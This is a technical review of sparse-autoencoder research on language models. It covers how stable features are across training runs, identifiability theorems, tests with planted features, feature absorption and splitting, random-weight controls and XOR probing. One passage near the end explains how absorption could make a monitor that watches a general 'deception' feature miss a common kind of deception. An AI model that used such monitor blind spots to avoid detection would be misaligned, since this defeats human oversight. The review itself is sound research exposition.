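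Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a given run still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description was right 86.5% of the time about which texts activated the feature. Its closest available match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

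Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 entries on 500 million tokens of activations, also from Pythia-160M, and got an average agreement between runs of about 0.80 with TopK. Common features were much more stable than rare ones. Features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 across runs, while the most common had 0.96. A language model also rated the similarity of the paired features' written explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.11 and 0.19 averaged 2.2, so features with similar directions tended to have similar meanings.

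### Why the two verdicts differ

An agreement of 0.80 is an average cosine over pairs of features, not the share of features that the runs have in common. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7. In Song and colleagues' data, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, but this threshold is looser than 0.7 and applies only to the decoder.

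| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M; Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M |
| Dictionary entries | 32,768; about 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Measure | Share of features with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder | Average cosine in the decoder |
| Result for TopK | 42%; 30% | 0.80 |

The autoencoders differed too. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were at least twice as large as Song and colleagues', and they found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. Song and colleagues tried many training settings and reported the ones with the highest agreement, so their 0.80 shows what is achievable rather than what is typical. Training length can't explain the difference, because Paulo and Belrose trained for 16 times as many tokens and found that longer training raises agreement.

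These differences make the headline figures compatible, but the two papers disagree about which kind of autoencoder is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with standard autoencoders than with TopK, even at the same sparsity, and suggest that the abrupt cut-off in TopK makes training less predictable. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable. Their standard autoencoder had many rarely active entries, which lowered its average and may explain part of the disagreement.

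Song and colleagues also compared TopK and standard autoencoders on synthetic data with 16 true directions in eight dimensions and three directions active at a time. TopK scored 0.97 against the true directions, and the standard autoencoder scored 0.63. But directions in only eight dimensions are often similar by chance. We estimate that two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would score about 0.6 after the best pairing, so the standard autoencoder may have recovered almost nothing.

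To explain the success of TopK, they cite a uniqueness theorem that uses the spark condition from the previous section. If two dictionaries of d entries satisfy this condition and exactly rebuild a suitable set of examples, using k active entries per example, then they are the same up to order and scale (which may be negative). The theorem requires k times the square of "d choose k" examples. For d = 16 and k = 3, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800, but the experiment used 50,000, so the theorem doesn't cover even this small case, although far fewer examples may be enough.

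Some disagreement between runs may also matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates, for each feature, the probability that a similar one appears in another run. Most of the accuracy in reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions comes from the stable features. Removing a single unstable feature has little effect, and most unstable features respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. The 30% figure is therefore less worrying if the goal is to approximate the network's behaviour, but it remains a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of its features.

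### The same dictionary can give different codes

Two runs could also agree on every direction and still use them differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore measure both the dictionary and the codes. (All three also worked on the earlier paper that separated statistical from structural identifiability.)

Let f and f' be the encoders of two independently trained autoencoders, and let D and D' be matrices whose columns are the dictionary entries. The autoencoder is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some signed permutation Π satisfies both

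‖f(x) - Πf'(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every input x, and ‖D - D'Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D,

where the errors ε_z and ε_D are small. This is the statistical identifiability defined earlier, with signed permutations as the permitted changes. The same Π has to work for the dictionary and for every code.

Their first theorem proves that a stable dictionary is not enough. For a small version of the construction, take four directions in a plane:

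- d1 = (1, 0)
- d2 = (0, 1)
- d3 = (2, 1)/√5
- d4 = (1, 2)/√5

Each code may use two of the dictionary vectors. The point (3, 3) equals 3d1 + 3d2 and also equals √5d3 + √5d4. One encoder could always use the first pair and another the second. Both would rebuild every point in the plane perfectly from the same dictionary, but their codes would have no active entries in common.

The theorem is weaker than the abstract's claim that separate runs are "likely" to produce different dictionaries and codes. It proves only that a dictionary with this problem exists. In the construction, all the dictionary's entries lie in a space with no more dimensions than a code has active entries, and a trained dictionary need not have this property. Experiments are needed to determine whether real codes are unstable.

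### A condition that makes the codes unique

In the example, subtracting one code from the other gives the weights (3, 3, -√5, -√5). They are far from 0, but the weighted sum of the directions is exactly 0. Codes are unique if the dictionary never shrinks a difference between two codes this much. The restricted isometry property, a standard condition from signal processing, requires

(1 - δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

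for some δ below 1 and every z with few non-zero entries. Nobody can check this for a large dictionary. With 4,096 entries and 40 active at a time, there are about 10^96 possible combinations.

Nelson and colleagues check it only where the data need it. Their approximate version takes the entries that are active for two observed inputs and requires the inequality to hold for every set of weights on those entries. For a set S of entries of length 1, they measure violations by

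R(S) = (1/|S|) × the sum of cos²(d_i, d_j) over all ordered pairs of different entries in S.

This measure is 0 if the entries are perpendicular, and it grows as they overlap. To save time, the calculation uses a single input instead of comparing pairs of inputs. It takes the 2k entries that the encoder weights most strongly for that input, which are the ones most likely to be confused with each other.

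The main theorem states that two autoencoders agree on both dictionary and codes, up to a signed permutation and a small error, if the data are varied and each autoencoder satisfies the approximate condition and reconstructs every input closely enough.

1. Each set of k active entries spans a flat patch of the activation space. If both autoencoders rebuild varied points on a patch accurately, some set of k entries in the second must span nearly the same patch.
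2. Choose two patches in the first autoencoder that share only the entry d_i. The matching patches in the second must also share exactly one entry, and it must be close to d_i or -d_i.
3. Repeating this for every entry gives a one-to-one matching. Once the entries match, the approximate condition forces the codes to match too.

After the paper's acceptance, its authors formalised the argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that one assumption was too weak. It required varied codes for each set of active entries in the first autoencoder, but step 1 needs varied codes that also share a set of active entries in the second. They repaired the proof by assuming that the codes for each set are spread over a region with positive volume.

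By our calculation, the explicit error bound allows a reconstruction error of at most about 0.007 for inputs of length 1 and k = 40, even in the most favourable case. The autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee agreement for these autoencoders, though it shows which properties help.

### Changing the autoencoder

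Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK autoencoder:

- **Negative weights.** TopK allows only positive weights, so a dictionary often spends two entries, d and -d, on one axis. AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the k weights that are largest in absolute value.
- **A penalty on R(S).** This discourages overlap between entries that are active together. With the first change, it gives the "identifiable sparse autoencoder", or iSAE.
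- **A multistep encoder.** An ordinary encoder computes the code in nearly one linear step. The new one revises its code five times, and the full model is called iSAE-ME.

They tested each version on synthetic data, on activations from Pythia-160M and on activations from the image model DINOv2. All the autoencoders had 4,096 entries with 40 active at a time. Their overlap score is the number of active entries in common divided by the number active in either run. The last column below converts this score into an approximate number of shared entries out of 40.

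| Data | Version | Squared reconstruction error | Dictionary agreement | Active entries in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 8 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 26 |
| | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.93 | 26 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 1.00 | 40 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 23 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 31 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 28 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | 22 |
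| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.84 | 27 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.86 | 28 |
| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.85 | 30 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.81 | 21 |

The TopK result on Pythia, 0.81, is close to the 0.80 that Song and colleagues reported. Yet for a typical input, the two runs shared only 23 of 40 active entries, an overlap that agreement between dictionaries doesn't measure.

On synthetic data, the changes work almost perfectly. AbsTopK already gives stable dictionaries, but its codes overlap much less. Keeping those dictionaries but replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best code raised the overlap from 26 entries to about 38. The simple encoder was therefore the main obstacle, which the multistep encoder removes.

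The results were different on real activations. On Pythia, allowing negative weights gave the largest gain, and adding the penalty undid part of it. The multistep encoder rebuilt the activations best, but its runs shared slightly fewer active entries than those of ordinary TopK. Agreement looked better when the measure included the size of the weights. The average distance between matched codes, relative to their length, fell from 0.49 with TopK to 0.30 with iSAE-ME and 0.21 with AbsTopK. On DINOv2, the penalty helped, but only by about two entries.

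No version improved both reconstruction and the choice of active entries on real data. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mostly from training, because different runs may reach different solutions, but they say the dictionaries may also be too small. Greater agreement didn't make the features clearly more useful. Ordinary TopK was slightly better than iSAE at recovering known concepts on Pythia and at removing misleading correlations.

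### When every run makes the same mistake

Song and colleagues recommend agreement between runs as a stand-in for recovery of the true features, because the two rose and fell together in their synthetic tests and agreement was usually lower. But errors that all runs share don't lower agreement.

Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular unit vectors a and b. Every dog is an animal, so the activations are 0 for an empty scene, a for a cat and a + b for a dog. We train a TopK autoencoder with two entries, only one of which can be active at a time.

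The autoencoder can't rebuild a + b from the true directions a and b, because that takes two active entries. It can rebuild every scene perfectly with a and (a + b)/√2. This is the only perfect solution up to order, so every successful run finds it and agreement between runs is 1. But the second entry means "animal and dog", and its cosine with the true "dog" direction is only 0.71. The score against the truth is therefore (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85.

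Choosing settings by agreement can make this worse. A dog scene really has two features, but if we allow two active entries, many pairs of directions can rebuild every scene. Different runs may then find different pairs, which lowers agreement. A researcher who picked the setting with the highest agreement would go back to one active entry and to the wrong "dog" feature.

The gap between agreement and recovery can be much larger with hidden bits. If every run learns (z1, z1z2, z1z3), up to order and sign, the runs have an agreement of 1 with each other but an MCC of 1/3 with the true bits.

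Changing only the random seed can't expose an error like this, but changing the sparsity, architecture or training tasks may, because the new learner might not share the old one's bias. To measure the error, we need features whose true values we know, such as ones planted in synthetic data.

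## Judging whether sparse autoencoders find the true features

Many researchers who train sparse autoencoders hope to show that a network's activations are sums of a few true feature directions and that the autoencoder finds those directions. Disagreement between runs is evidence against this claim. We can't confirm it from agreement between runs, so we need a proof or a test in which we already know the true features.

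In symbols, the claim starts from

x = a1f1 + a2f2 + ... + anfn,

where x is the list of activations, each f is a feature direction, and each a is the strength of that feature, which is usually 0. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a model that reads about a muddy footprint and a broken window. It needs both facts to predict the word "burglary", so its activations contain a direction for each. Chen and colleagues don't allow negative strengths, because the opposite of a feature's direction would often stand for an unrelated or contradictory concept.

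### What a proof needs

A proof needs five conditions:

1. Each feature is a single direction. A network that arranged the days of the week in a circle would break this condition, because a circle takes two dimensions.
2. Few features are active at once. In a space of 100 dimensions, any 100 independent directions can rebuild every activation, so a code with 100 active entries says nothing about which directions are true.
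3. The directions are distinct enough. If one direction is the sum of two others, nobody can tell that feature from the other two together.
4. Features occur in varied combinations. If two features always appear together at equal strength, the activations only ever contain their sum.
5. The encoder is strong enough. Even with the right dictionary, it must work out which entries are active, and an ordinary encoder has only one weighted sum and one threshold per entry for this.

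Squires and Ravikumar prove that the first four conditions are enough for the activations to determine the features up to order and scale. Stated exactly, these conditions require that at most s features are active at once, that every set of s features can be active together at any strengths, and that any 2s directions are linearly independent (the spark condition from earlier).

Like the proof for identifiable sparse autoencoders, this proof locates each feature where flat patches meet. With three features and s = 2, the possible codes fill the three coordinate planes. Switching to another dictionary that explains the same activations must map these planes onto one another, so it also maps the axes where the planes meet onto axes. Every feature in one dictionary is therefore a multiple of one feature in the other.

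Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the spark condition, so Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training. An exact check is impractical for a large dictionary. A faster check uses the largest absolute cosine μ between two entries, because any 2s entries are linearly independent whenever 1 + 1/μ is above 2s, where s is the number of active entries. By our calculation, this check can't succeed at realistic sizes. With 73,728 entries in 2,304 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.02, however well we spread the entries out. The check can confirm the condition for at most 24 active entries, while the autoencoders of this size discussed below have 80 or more. These autoencoders may still satisfy the condition.

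### What training finds

Even when the data determine the features uniquely, training may not find them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) analyse a simple autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share the same weights. They find that it recovers the true features exactly only when those features are so rare that two are almost never active together.

One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first lies along one axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. If the true strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activations are (0.5, 0.2), because the last two features mostly cancel. The autoencoder estimates the strengths as (0.5, 0.2, 0). It rebuilds the activations perfectly, although two of the three strengths are each wrong by 0.8. No other encoder could do better, since the activations are the same whenever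 the second strength exceeds the third by 0.2.

In another example, the encoder causes part of the error. Three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the true strengths are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The three directions cancel when added together, so we can subtract 0.3 from every strength without changing the activations. The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) therefore reproduces them exactly with two active features. The autoencoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), so it misses a feature that a stronger encoder could have found.

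Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when features are extremely rare and the dictionary has exactly as many entries as there are features. But with ReLU units, the solution isn't always unique. Suppose four features point north, east, south and west. A dictionary whose entries point north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west also rebuilds every activation perfectly, because equal amounts of north-east and south-east add up to east. It uses two entries instead of one, but the training loss in this analysis doesn't penalize that. Allowing only one active entry would rule out this second dictionary.

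As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to activation coordinates that mix more features. They report that this makes the learned features easier to interpret. Reweighting can't restore strengths that the activations no longer contain, as in the example with opposite directions.

Chen and colleagues prove a more positive result for a different training method, called bias adaptation. Each entry of an autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a number called the bias, which controls how easily the entry becomes active. Bias adaptation adjusts the biases during training so that every entry is usually off but none stays off forever. They prove that this method recovers all the true features when the data come from their statistical model, in which activations are sparse, non-negative sums of features. Their analysis focuses on the case where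 features outnumber dimensions, as researchers expect in language models. The proof relies on a wide autoencoder for a good starting point and analyses a simplified form of the training.

They then trained a variant, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It was among the best methods at rebuilding activations using few entries, and its features were more consistent across runs than TopK's. These experiments can't show that the features are the true ones, because nobody knows whether a language model's activations follow the statistical model.

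### Tests with planted features

On synthetic data, we can choose the true features and see whether an autoencoder finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each synthetic activation was a sum of about 20 of them with random positive strengths. The autoencoders had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data.

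They tested TopK and three other architectures. BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a whole batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. All features were equally common in one version of the test, while in the other the most common feature appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

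| Architecture | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three weaker architectures still explained about 67% of the variance when the features were equally common, and all four explained about 71% when some were more common than others. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because we estimate that a greedy search could explain about 90% of the variance with 20 directions chosen from 3,200 random ones. With so many directions in so few dimensions, some combination of 20 lies close to almost any activation.

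The failures with equally common features did not come from ambiguity in the data. Random directions in 100 dimensions meet the spark condition for up to 50 active features, so the true dictionary is the only exact explanation, and TopK found it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active entries allows fewer alternative solutions.

When some features were more common than others, the autoencoders found almost only the most common ones. We calculate from the frequencies that the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An autoencoder can therefore miss most of the features and still rebuild most of the data, and a safety researcher may be looking for a feature that rarely appears.

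The planted features were independent of one another, unlike real features. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four architectures on a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active entries, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest entry was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. Using 100 active entries raised TopK's average to 0.83, while the others stayed at or below 0.50.

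TopK also depends on choosing the right number of active entries. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Chen and colleagues' own test with 128 planted features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active entries but only 23.4% with 50. GBA recovered all of them when its target frequencies covered the true ones, but only five (3.9%) when they did not. Chen and colleagues describe GBA as needing no tuning, but this result shows that it needs a suitable range of target frequencies. On a real model, nobody knows the true frequencies or the true number of active features.

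### Absorbed, split and merged features

When one feature implies another, or features occur together, an autoencoder can fit the activations well but learn the wrong directions. David Chanin and colleagues studied several such distortions in two 2025 papers. Small examples show how each can arise.

The first distortion is absorption. In the earlier example with perpendicular directions a for "animal" and b for "dog", an autoencoder limited to one active entry learned (a + b)/√2 as its "dog" entry. The same error can occur even when the autoencoder can use two entries. A dog scene, a + b, needs a total weight of 2 with the true dictionary but only about 1.41 with the wrong one, so a penalty on total weight favours the wrong dictionary.

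The "animal" entry is now active for cats and inactive for dogs, because the "dog" entry has absorbed the general feature. A ReLU encoder can easily produce this behaviour by computing the "animal" entry from the direction a - b, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. Interpreting an inactive "animal" entry as the absence of an animal would therefore be wrong for every dog.

Absorption is possible here because every dog is an animal. If "dog" sometimes occurred alone, the activations would be b, the "dog" direction by itself. The wrong dictionary could rebuild them only by subtracting its "animal" entry from its combined "dog" and "animal" entry, and ReLU units can't output the negative coefficient this requires. This is why the uniqueness theorem requires features to occur in varied combinations.

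A larger dictionary can also split a feature. Suppose "dog", "terrier" and "hound" have perpendicular directions d, t and h. Terriers and hounds are equally common, and they produce d + 0.5t and d + 0.5h respectively. If the autoencoder has only one entry for dogs, its best direction is d + 0.25t + 0.25h, which leaves 10% of the squared length unexplained. With two entries, it can use one for each breed and reconstruct both perfectly. The true dictionary would need two active entries for each dog, with a total weight of 1.5, while a single breed entry needs a weight of only about 1.12. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary with no general "dog" entry, even if there is room for all three true directions.

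If the dictionary is too small, it can merge correlated features. Suppose that "animal" and "outdoors" have perpendicular unit directions a and o, and that 70% of scenes with an animal are outdoors, compared with 30% of scenes without one. The dictionary has no entry for "outdoors", but it has one that is active at strength 1 exactly when an animal is present. The best direction for reconstructing the activations with this entry is the average activation with an animal minus the average without one, which is a + (0.7 - 0.3)o = a + 0.4o. Its cosine with the true "animal" direction is 0.93, so a matching test would probably count it as correct. But using it to add an animal to a scene would also shift the scene towards "outdoors".

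Enlarging the dictionary can separate merged features, but it can also split others, so there may be no size that avoids both problems. Patrick Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that sparse autoencoders don't find a "canonical" set of units, meaning one basic set that everyone should use. The dog example shows part of the difficulty, because one entry per breed describes the activations exactly, and so does a general "dog" entry with a second entry for the breed. If the network computes with "dog", we have a reason to prefer the second description, but the activations alone don't show whether it does.

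Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, separate four possible causes when an autoencoder fails to find a feature:

- The feature may not be a single direction.
- The sparsity rule may favour other features.
- The training data may contain too few examples.
- The encoder may choose the wrong code.

They recommend changing one of these at a time while holding the others fixed. A good reconstruction score doesn't show whether something is wrong or which of them is at fault.

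### Autoencoders with random parts

On a real language model, researchers usually judge autoencoders by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these measures would reveal a failure. They trained ordinary autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
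- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, the weighted sums that determine when entries become active stay random. The thresholds and the dictionary still learn.

The researchers then compared the versions on four measures. The first was explained variance. The second was interpretability, for which a language model described an entry based on the passages that activated it most, then used that description to predict which other passages would activate the entry. The third, probing, tested how well the single best entry could classify a concept such as sentiment. The fourth, causal editing, tested whether changing part of the code could make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

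The table gives results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active entries.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best restricted version scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures rather than of sparse autoencoders themselves.

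The summary figures slightly overstate how well the restricted versions perform, because they use the best version for each measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one, and neither version comes close to full training on every measure. Across both models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Full training therefore usually helps, but often by less than we would expect if the restricted versions were meaningless.

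The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature. That requires substantial learning, since two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with a feature. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Learning in the decoder therefore explains some of the result, but probably not all of it.

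Some of the tests barely distinguish a working autoencoder from a broken one. On Llama 3 8B, one autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with the five best entries for each concept, because a defender could argue that features work in groups and shouldn't be tested one entry at a time. With five entries, full training led the best restricted version by about 3 to 7 percentage points. They also argue that defending the method this way means giving up its main attraction, since researchers label and edit entries one at a time.

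Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a related control in which Thomas Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. In several settings, autoencoders trained on the random model scored similarly overall to those trained on the real one.

### Screening features with fake copies

In a large dictionary, some entries will correlate with any given label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each entry with a fake copy of itself.

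1. Create a fake copy of every entry's activity. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, but they carry no extra information about the label.
2. Train one classifier to predict the label from the originals and copies together.
3. For each entry, let W be the absolute weight of the original minus that of its copy.
4. Keep the entries with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which (1 + the number with W ≤ -t) divided by the number with W ≥ t is at most 0.1.

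If an entry adds no information about the label, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. The aim is for at most 10% of the selected entries, on average, to be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active entries of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method kept 129 entries, about a quarter. The formula implies that at most 11 entries had equally strong negative values.

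Enkhbayar's test measures whether an entry helps to predict sentiment when we already know the others. That is not enough to support Enkhbayar's interpretation of the selected entries as genuine features and the rest as noise or spurious correlations. A perfectly accurate "French" entry would probably fail, and so might two near-duplicate sentiment entries, since each adds little once we know the other. Wrong directions can also pass. The merged entry a + 0.4o would do well in a test about animals, and even a random direction can carry information about a label.

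The 10% figure is approximate because it requires fake copies that match the full distribution of the originals, and Enkhbayar draws them from a Gaussian approximation. The activity of an autoencoder's entries is far from Gaussian, since it is never negative and often exactly 0.

### Which uses need the true features

A feature can be useful without being one of the true hidden features. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims: that an autoencoder recovered the true structure, that a description of a feature predicts when it is active, that the model uses the feature in its own computation, and that the feature helps with a task. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others.

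| Use | Does it need true features? | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text | No | Accuracy on new text, compared with a probe on the raw activations |
| Steering a model | No | The intended effect and side effects, compared with simpler ways of steering |
| Suggesting hypotheses | No | Each hypothesis separately |
| Concluding that a concept is absent | Yes, for that concept | Varied examples of the concept, to see whether the entry misses any |
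| Explaining how a model reached an answer | Yes, in the sense of features the model uses | Interventions that rule out other routes to the answer |
| Listing everything a model represents | Yes, all of them | Recovery of planted features, since real models have no answer key |

For classification and steering, autoencoders should be judged mainly by whether they beat simpler methods. In one benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, adding a direction computed from the activations scored 84.5, while the same approach with an autoencoder's features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe or a direct steering direction when the target is known. They see a stronger case for autoencoders when researchers want to discover concepts they hadn't thought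 to look for.

An autoencoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so replacing them with its output after editing a feature changes more than that feature. To isolate the edit, we can add only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activations. The result may still not resemble any activations that the model would produce naturally.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, in which researchers edit along a direction with two parts, one that correlates with the concept but has no effect on the output, and another that affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit carries information from the first part to the second and changes the answer by a route the model did not use before. The edit can therefore control the model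 even though it gives a wrong explanation of how the model works.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for AI safety. Absorption could cause such false confidence. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a general "deception" entry activates. If the dictionary also has an entry for one common kind of deception, the general entry may stay inactive for that kind, as the "animal" entry did for dogs.

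## Telling a basic feature from a combination in a language model

Linear probes can read the XOR of two unrelated features from a language model's activations, even when the model has no obvious use for it. A researcher who expected the opposite found this in January 2024 in experiments on LLaMA-2-13B.

The inputs were short statements that a city is or is not in a certain country, each beginning with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Three yes/no features varied: whether the speaker was Alice, whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true. The researcher took the 5,120 activations at the final full stop in layer 14, trained probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. Probes for XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case the researcher tried, including "the speaker is Alice" XOR "the statement contains 'not'", which has no natural meaning. The result also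 held for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

As we saw with the three-bit scene, a linear rule that has only the two separate features can get an XOR right at most 75% of the time. The probes in LLaMA-2-13B must therefore have used something else in the activations. This may not hold for other models. In a quick replication attempt on another model, probes for the speaker's name and for the sentiment of a product review were each over 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR never exceeded 75%.

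### Why a probe can't choose the basis

We can write the two features as a and b, each +1 or -1, so that their XOR is the product ab. If a, b and ab are all readable, a model with the features (a, b) passes the same probing tests as a model with the features (a, ab). These pairs are the true bits and the rival from the start of the report, so probing, which was the easiest way to tell them apart, no longer works.

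The geometry does not favour (a, b) over (a, ab) either, if the model also stores ab. If it stored only a and b, along perpendicular directions of equal strength, the four settings would form the corners of a square, whose eight symmetries are exactly the eight signed permutations of two bits. Storing ab along a third perpendicular direction at the same strength moves the corners to (1, 1, 1), (1, -1, -1), (-1, 1, -1) and (-1, -1, 1). These points are all the same distance apart, so they form a regular tetrahedron, which has 24 symmetries, one for each relabelling of the four settings, including the one that replaces (a, b) with (a, ab).

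Linear probes can't read every combination of many features. N features have 2^N parities, and a theorem of Jürgen Forster implies that linear probes can read all of them only if there are at least about 2^(N/2) activations. With 5,120 activations, that is possible for at most 24 features. But there could still be room for the XOR of every pair of features. A hundred features have 4,950 such XORs, and in 5,120 dimensions, all 5,050 features and XORs could have perpendicular directions.

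### What might mark the basic features

Basic features may vary more strongly than their combinations. In LLaMA-2-13B, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onward. If we shrink the tetrahedron even slightly along its XOR direction, its only remaining symmetries are the eight signed permutations of the basic features. A reliable difference in strength would therefore let a learner tell basic features from their combinations.

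It would also explain why probes often work on new kinds of text. Suppose we train a probe for a on texts where b is always +1. On those texts ab equals a, so the probe uses both directions, in proportion to their strengths. If a is r times as strong as ab, the probe's score is (r² + 1)a in training and (r² - 1)a on texts where b is -1. If the strengths are equal, the second score is 0 and the probe is no better than chance. If r = 2, the score shrinks from 5 to 3 in size but keeps the correct sign. In the experiments, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" did much worse on statements with it.

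Strength is an unreliable guide, however, because it depends on the sample. A feature that is -1 in only 1% of texts varies very little, while its XOR with an evenly split feature varies as much as the evenly split one. The researcher avoided this problem by using balanced data. Some combinations also matter more than their parts. For example, the truth of a statement about a city is an XOR of "the city is in that country" and "the statement contains 'not'", and representing it strongly would help a model that tracks truth.

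Another explanation is that the XORs are by-products. From the expansion of max(a, b) we get

ab = 1 + a + b - 2 max(a, b),

so a model that computes "a or b" for some purpose also makes the XOR readable. The same is true of any of the ten ±1 functions of two bits whose expansions contain ab. It may even be enough that the model represents a slightly differently when b is present, since a probe can pick up a small but consistent difference.

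Random nonlinear processing alone doesn't seem to make XORs readable. When the researcher shuffled the model's weights, "Alice" and "not" were still readable, but the probe for their XOR did no better than the 75% accuracy possible when the XOR isn't represented. But in a small test with random networks, XORs did become readable when the input contained many copies of each feature. So readable XORs may be by-products of useful computation, redundancy or both.

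If an XOR is a by-product, nothing later in the model needs to use it. We can test this causally by changing the activations along the direction for ab, leaving a and b alone, and seeing whether the output changes. If it doesn't, that suggests the model doesn't use the XOR on those inputs. If it does, the result is harder to interpret, because a direction need not have one fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added to the activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered one task well but together steered an unrelated one. An edit at one strength therefore can't establish what a direction stands for.

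### A truth direction with no marked end

The XOR experiments grew out of a dispute about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find a direction for truth without labels. CCS turns each question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. A linear probe gives them probabilities p+ and p- of being true, and training minimises the average of

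(p+ + p- - 1)² + min(p+, p-)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be close to 0. The loss is 0 exactly when the probe gives one statement probability 1 and the other probability 0.

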